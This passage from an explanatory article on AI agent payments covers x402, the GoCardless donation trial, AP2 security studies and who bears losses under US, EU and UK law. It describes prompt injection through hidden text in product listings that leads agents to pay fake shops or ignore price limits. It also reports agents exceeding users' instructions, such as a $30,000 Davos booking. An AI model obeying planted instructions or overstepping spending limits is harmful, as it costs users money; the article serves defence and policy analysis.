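HTTP/1.1 402 Payment Required
Content-Type: application/json

{"price":"0.01","currency":"USDC","network":"base",
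 "pay_to":"SELLER_ADDRESS"}
```

(This reply is simplified.) USDC is a digital currency designed to stay worth one US dollar, and Base is the blockchain that records the payment. The agent's wallet signs a payment for one cent, and the agent repeats its request with the payment attached. The server, or an intermediary called a facilitator, verifies the payment and settles it on the blockchain. The server then returns the forecast.

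Since a 402 can also mean a declined card, a harness has to read the body before it decides whether to pay or stop.

A signature proves that the wallet's key was used to sign the payment, but the agent's software can use that key without asking anyone. *Hardening x402* (2026) describes the protocol as a way for agents to pay "without human approval, at machine speed". That makes sense for a one-cent forecast, because the purchase is too small to be worth interrupting the owner. The owner can limit the agent's possible losses to $20 by keeping only that much in the wallet.

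Privacy is another weakness. Each payment includes the address of the purchased resource, a description and a reason in plain text. The server and the facilitator receive these before the payment settles. If an agent buys an article about a disease and includes a patient's name in the reason, the companies that run the server and the facilitator can read the name. The harness should remove such details before the wallet signs.

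x402 has the clearest evidence of use among the designs here that need new software on the seller's side. Jiang and colleagues cite the project's own figure of more than 75 million transactions in 30 days. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines over 119 million transactions on two blockchains and counts more than 60,000 sellers and 360,000 buyers across 15 facilitators. These figures don't show how many people let agents spend their money, because one person can own many wallets and a program can make thousands of tiny payments.

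### The GoCardless trial

The payment company GoCardless kept the agent away from the sensitive steps altogether. GoCardless' *What we learned building the UK’s first agentic bank payment* (2026) describes a live donation to Trussell, a charity that supports food banks. The company made the payment under a testing programme run by the UK's financial regulator. The donor used Direct Debit, in which a payer gives an organisation permission to collect money from a bank account. (This permission is also called a mandate, but it has nothing to do with AP2.)

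The donor talks to an agent on a website. When they are ready to give, the agent opens a GoCardless form inside the chat, where the donor enters and confirms their details. The model never receives these details, only status messages such as "payer confirmed". For a one-off payment, the donor would also approve it in their banking app.

Two tokens protect the process. One identifies the business to GoCardless, and the business keeps it out of the model's context. The other lasts for a single donor's session, and only the secure form can use it. If either token is missing or invalid, the process stops.

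GoCardless also fixes the amount before the conversation starts and ties it to a product or checkout option. The agent doesn't set the amount, so it can't mix up dollars and cents or talk a donor into a different sum. The business learns the result from GoCardless's systems, not from the agent's message. Donors' agents connect to a different MCP server from the one businesses use to manage their accounts, so an attack in a donor's chat can't reach the tools for business data.

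Before the launch, employees tried to break the system in almost 400 conversations. They entered nonsense text, invented emergencies and pretended to be colleagues who needed confidential information. GoCardless reports that the agent refused or steered back to donations every time. Even if all 400 had been serious attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. Many were probably much weaker than the attacks in the injection benchmarks, and the company was testing its own product. Keeping the form separate from the model is better evidence of safety, because it protects the bank details even if someone fools the agent.

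The design only works in a chat program that can display the form, which rules out voice assistants, and a person has to be there to fill it in. It would suit Dana if she wanted to approve a purchase at checkout, but not if she wanted the agent to wait for a lower price.

### Independent security tests

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 0.2 of AP2 and lists 48 threats. It assumes that the cryptography works and that software follows the specification, so an attacker can't forge a mandate. The attacker can still tamper with what the agent reads before it drafts a mandate, such as product listings, messages from the shop's agent and tool results. Dana could then validly sign a mandate that doesn't reflect what she wanted.

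Eight threats scored "high" in at least one system setup. The score is roughly the average of two ratings out of ten, one for ordinary severity and one for how much using agents makes the problem worse. For example, poisoned information before signing scores (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2. The factor of 0.97 lowers the score slightly because the attack exists only as a demonstration. These scores help developers decide what to fix first, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

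The researchers demonstrated attacks that cover all eight, along with defences. They built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2, so their results show that the attacks are possible but are little evidence about the shops and wallets that may use AP2 later. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an earlier test that used the older mandates, reached a similar conclusion. It built a working prototype and attacked it with prompt injection, to which AP2 is exposed because a language model still interprets the user's request.

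Jiang and colleagues looked for flaws in the rules of four protocols: AP2, x402, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Machine Payments Protocol, which also adds payments to HTTP requests. They translated the rules into a model for Tamarin, a program that either proves that a property always holds in the model or finds a sequence of events that breaks it.

One property was that a seller should deliver only after the payment is final. The x402 rules for the Cardano blockchain recommend waiting for confirmation, but they also let a seller deliver while the payment is still in a queue. The network can drop a payment from that queue, so the seller may deliver without being paid. When the researchers required confirmation in their model, Tamarin proved that the seller could no longer deliver before the payment was final.

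Their 86 cases included 46 known problems or control tests and 40 new findings. They demonstrated ten of these on real software or with other executable examples. The rest apply only to the models, and a careful company may already have added the missing check. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* found related weaknesses, including servers that could deliver several times for one payment and buyers who paid but received nothing. Most of these problems arise between steps that are each valid. A company that adopts one of these protocols should therefore test the whole purchase, including lost replies and repeated requests, as well as the signatures.

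## Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly

When an agent buys something the customer never wanted and the shop won't take it back, who loses the money depends largely on whether the payment was authorised. "Authorised" has different meanings in computing, banking and law.

Suppose Dana again sets a limit of $100 for running shoes, but this time her agent pays $140:

| Who decides | What makes a payment authorised | The $140 payment |
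|---|---|---|
| The payment service's software | A valid credential that permits the request | Authorised, unless the credential contains the limit |
| Dana's bank | Dana gave the agent her credentials, or the bank followed an agreed security procedure | Usually authorised |
| A court, if Dana sues the agent's provider | The agent stayed within the authority that Dana gave it | Probably not authorised |

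An article about loss allocation on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' analyses, calls such purchases "misauthorized". The customer did delegate something to a genuine agent, and the shop may have had good reason to accept the order, but the purchase still feels unauthorised to her. The parties will disagree about whether a purchase belongs in this category. Dana might call it fraud, while the shop might call it an ordinary sale that she regrets.

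CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes a case reported by the New York Times. Sebastian Heyneman, who founded a technology start-up, told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It got him one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. Andrew Lee, whose company Tasklet made the agent, said such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. A check on the amount could have blocked this only if Heyneman had set a spending limit.

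### Three cases under US law

In the first case, Dana's agent pays $94 for shoes that meet her stated conditions but that she would never have chosen. In the second, it pays $140. In the third, hidden text in a product listing leads it to pay $94 to a fake shop. US law has no special rules for payments by AI agents, so who bears the loss depends on how Dana pays. The legal account below follows another Mondaq analysis, written for companies that offer or accept agent payments.

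The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, cover debit card payments and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account. If Dana gave the agent her credentials so that it could pay, its payments count as authorised by default, even when it goes beyond what she intended. She can end this for later payments by telling her bank that the agent may no longer pay. The notice has to reach the bank, so deleting the agent's app is probably not enough.

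Credit cards come under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z. Under these rules, a payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Actual authority comes from what Dana told the agent, and implied authority covers whatever the task reasonably requires. Apparent authority depends on what other people could conclude from her behaviour. Dana may have made the agent look entitled to spend $140 by giving it a working card, though the Mondaq analysis describes this as arguable, not certain. These concepts developed for human agents, and a court would have to decide how far they apply to software.

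Credit card customers can also dispute goods they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. The card issuer investigates, and if it returns the money, the shop usually bears the loss. Dana's claim for the $94 shoes would be weak because the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered. She would have to show that she never accepted them, for instance by sending them back at once. According to the analysis, merchants should expect some customers to present regret as a failure of delivery.

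Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form, covers commercial payment orders and all wire transfers. A business and its bank can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a code from a registered device. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the business, even if nobody there authorised it. If the bookkeeping agent can produce the code and hidden text in the printer's invoice leads it to send $120 to a thief, the business probably can't recover the money from its bank. A spending limit would help only if the business had agreed on it with the bank.

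This table applies the rules to the three cases. In the last column, a business makes the same purchases by bank transfer. The entries are judgements about a claim through the bank or card issuer, not predictions of what a court would do.

| Case | Debit card | Credit card | Business transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong shoes for $94 | Dana bears the loss | Probably Dana, unless she can show that she did not accept the shoes | The business bears the loss |
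| $140 instead of $100 | Probably Dana | Unsettled, because it depends on apparent authority | The business, unless the bank ignored an agreed limit |
| Payment to a fake shop | Unsettled, though the default rule favours the bank | Dana can dispute the charge because no shoes arrived | The business, if the bank followed the procedure |

The third case is harder than one in which the thief uses a stolen card number himself, because Dana's own agent made the payment with credentials she gave it. An October 2026 article on Mondaq distinguishes between an agent that misread its instructions, a real agent under a criminal's control, and a criminal's agent that impersonates a real one. These situations could lead to very different legal outcomes, but they may be hard to tell apart early in a dispute.

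### Dana's claim against the agent's provider

Even if the bank owes Dana nothing, she may have a claim against the company that provides her agent. According to the lawyers' analysis of US law, the position between customer and bank is largely settled, and the greater risk lies in disputes between the customer and the agent's provider. The statutes leave these disputes to common-law principles, which courts apply case by case. The result depends on what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

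Dana's strongest claim is over the $140 payment, because she stated the limit and the agent broke it. But if she keeps the shoes, the provider could argue that it owes her at most the extra $40.

It is harder to decide who bears the loss when the user left a condition unstated. In one example from the analysis, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the traveller set but leaves her only one hour to change planes, clear customs and check her bags in again. She could argue that any request for a ticket includes the condition that a person can use it. Dana would find it much harder to argue that her request ruled out orange shoes.

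A provider could reduce such disputes by making users read and accept the shop's terms before each purchase. According to the analysis, this would reduce risk more effectively, but it would also make the product less attractive, since people use these agents to avoid that work.

### Where European law differs

European law places more weight on consent to the payment. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015 and the UK's Payment Services Regulations of 2017, a payment is unauthorised if the payer did not consent to it in the form agreed with her bank. If Dana denies that she consented, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment, and a record that someone used her card or login does not necessarily prove that she authorised it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. Dana may have to bear up to €50 in the EU or £35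 in the UK if a thief used her card, and the whole loss if she was grossly negligent. EU lawmakers reached a political agreement in November 2025 on a regulation to replace the directive, so some details will change.

This could reverse the result for an overpayment by debit card. If Dana approved a payment of €100 and the agent sent €140, she can argue that she never consented to the larger sum, and dynamic linking should have stopped it. Her position is weaker if she gave the agent her banking password, because customers must take reasonable steps to protect such credentials and the bank might call sharing them gross negligence. Banks can also agree on less protective terms with many business customers.

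If an agent buys the wrong shoes, consumer law matters more than payment law. Shoppers in the EU and the UK can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. US law has no such general right for online purchases. The European right excludes some purchases, such as hotel rooms and event tickets for a fixed date, so it would not help with some of the most expensive mistakes an agent could make.

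Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. Regulators designed this rule for deceived people, and it is unclear whether it covers a deceived agent. It does not cover card payments.

In its Agentic Ready programme, Visa had cardholders authenticate agents' purchases with passkeys, which a person can unlock with, for example, a fingerprint. Visa says this supports the European authentication rules. Like dynamic linking, a passkey is evidence that Dana approved the payment, but not that Dana approved the shoes.

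### What Visa requires from agent platforms

Card networks add private rules to these laws. Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, 2026). According to the Mondaq analysis of US law, the framework requires a platform that lets agents buy to register with Visa, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction.

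A platform that follows the rules will probably avoid fines from the network, but Dana can still sue it for breaking its contract or exceeding her instructions. Witherspoon and his co-authors, in a summary from their law firm Stinson, also point out that most consumer protection rules assume that the merchant deals directly with the consumer at the point of sale. When an agent makes the purchase, the shop may have shown its return policy only to the agent.

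Visa's rules now matter to many more shoppers, because the company connected its network to ChatGPT in June. In the Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* (2026), Visa's product chief Jack Forestell said that disputes would still depend on whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He acknowledged a harder case, in which both did their part but "something happened in the middle". He said Visa is changing how it collects data to prevent that, but this doesn't settle who bears the loss if it happens anyway.

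### American Express's promised protection

American Express went further in April 2026 and promised to protect customers from charges caused by an agent's error. The conditions appear in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*:

- The customer has a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent is registered with the company and uses its developer kit.
- The agent has sent American Express the purchase instructions that the customer approved.
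- The purchase deviates from those instructions.
- The customer has started a return with the shop, where that is possible.

The protection would cover the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error. Claims may fail if the instruction was subjective or impossible to verify, and the terms give "best" and "really nice" as examples. American Express worded this as a promise for the future and reserves the right to change it. In October, according to ABC Money, the company had still not published the full terms.

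The table applies the conditions to Dana, assuming she has an eligible card and tries to return the shoes:

| What happens | Likely result |
|---|---|
| She approves "women's size 9", and the agent buys a men's 9 | Covered |
| She approves a $100 limit, and the agent pays $140 | Covered |
| She asks for "the best running shoes" and dislikes them | Probably not covered |
| She approves women's shoes by mistake, and the agent buys them | Not covered, because the agent followed the instructions |
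| A criminal takes control of the agent | Handled as fraud, not as agent error |
| Her agent isn't registered | Not covered |

The first row matches the examples in Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* (2026), which include the wrong size, colour and merchant.

Musat (2026), who interviewed American Express's head of innovation, adds the rule about criminals in the table and reports that merchants would also be protected from chargebacks, in which the card company takes a disputed payment back from the merchant. The loss would then fall on American Express or the agent's provider, and the published terms don't specify which. American Express can offer this protection more easily than most banks because it issues the card, runs the network and handles the merchant's side of the payment. The cost of the protection is still unknown. In October, American Express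 had not seen any rise in disputes from agent purchases, according to Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026).

### JPMorgan's block

JPMorgan Chase avoids some of these disputes by refusing the payment. According to PYMNTS, The Wall Street Journal reported on 13 November 2026 that the bank blocks AI agents from shopping with credit card numbers its customers have given them. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup with the customers' permission. Dana's agent may be able to buy shoes with one of her cards but not another. Stripe lets agents buy with a one-time virtual card, though merchants complain that it counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept.

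In October, JPMorgan had confirmed a separate block on agents that log in to customers' accounts. It also warned that customers who authorise outside agents risk taking on liability, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). Other banks, including some whose cards agents can use in shops, also restrict agent logins. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* points out that a customer's consent to a tool doesn't mean the bank permits it.

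The banks' concern is plausible, but there is little evidence of harm so far. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* describes reports of agents attempting more than customers had asked for, but mentions no confirmed losses. Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because an agent could move a customer's savings to an account that pays more interest. Blocking agents stops purchases customers want as well as mistaken ones, and may push customers towards methods the bank finds harder to recognise.

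### Where the loss should fall

One common principle is to place a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, which is often the agent's provider. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). A provider can correct a fault once for all its users and spread the cost of the remaining errors among them. If one purchase in 500 went wrong and lost $50, covering the losses would cost ten cents per purchase. Meta already includes free coverage with its agent of up to $1,000 per claim for problems such as damage, loss and price drops, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. The main objection is that users who bear no loss have less reason to give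 clear instructions and might report purchases they regret as errors. There may also be no provider to pay, for instance if Dana runs a free model on her own computer.

The case for leaving the loss with users is that they choose the agent, benefit from it and know what they want. They can set a low limit or ask to approve each purchase. But they can't know in advance how a model will interpret a request, and nobody can write down every condition beforehand. Making users pay for every error would also give providers little reason to improve their agents.

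A shop can often limit the loss by taking back the goods and reselling them, and it controls how clearly it describes them. But it may have filled a valid order from a recognised platform with no sign of a problem. According to the Mondaq article on loss allocation, the merchant's position is reasonable because commerce would not work if every shop had to reconstruct what each customer had told her agent. Large merchants can shift the risk to the platform by contract, but small ones often lack the bargaining power. A shop with many chargebacks may also face penalties or lose its payment processor.

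Banks already investigate disputes and can spread losses over millions of customers. But a bank can't prevent most wrong purchases if it never receives the customer's instructions to the agent. If it had to pay for them anyway, it would have a strong reason to block agents altogether, as JPMorgan does.

Dividing losses by cause seems fairer than applying a single rule. The provider should pay when its agent breaks a recorded limit, since it could have enforced that limit with ordinary code. The bank should pay if it ignores a limit it agreed to or a notice that the agent is no longer authorised to pay. If the agent stays within clear limits but makes a choice the user dislikes, the user should bear the loss, preferably with an easy way to return the goods. The hardest case is when a stranger's hidden text tricks the agent into paying, because the stranger has usually disappeared. The provider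 should probably bear that loss because it chooses the agent's defences, but a platform that hosted a listing containing the text may share the blame.

### Records for a dispute

Any such division depends on evidence, and no single party has all of it:

| Party | What it needs to show | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| User | What she approved, and when she withdrew permission | Her own copy of the instruction and limits; dated notices to the bank and provider |
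| Agent's provider | That the agent was genuine and followed the instruction | The approval screen as the user saw it; tool calls; the web pages the agent read |
| Merchant | That it received a valid order and fulfilled it | The signed order; the product description and terms at the time; proof of delivery |
| Bank or card issuer | That it authenticated the payment and followed its own rules | Authentication logs; the agreed security procedure; any notice from the customer |

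According to the Mondaq analysis of US law, a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough, because the record has to establish what the consumer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions. The October article on Mondaq adds that the parties must be able to authenticate these records, preserve them and link them to a particular transaction. It also advises companies to check whether their contracts give them access to an agent platform's logs, since without that access they may be unable to contest a charge.

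The records of Dana's $140 purchase could distinguish between the possible causes. If the approved limit was $100, the agent's request contained 14000 cents, and the pages it had read contained no outside instructions, the agent or its harness made the mistake. If a listing contained hidden instructions for agents to ignore price limits, manipulation is the likely cause. If the order was signed with a key that her provider never issued, an impostor probably placed it. If the approval record shows a limit of $150, Dana may have mistyped it, or the screen may have shown a different figure from the one saved. Only a copy of what she saw could settle that question, so she should keep her own rather than rely on the company she may have to sue.
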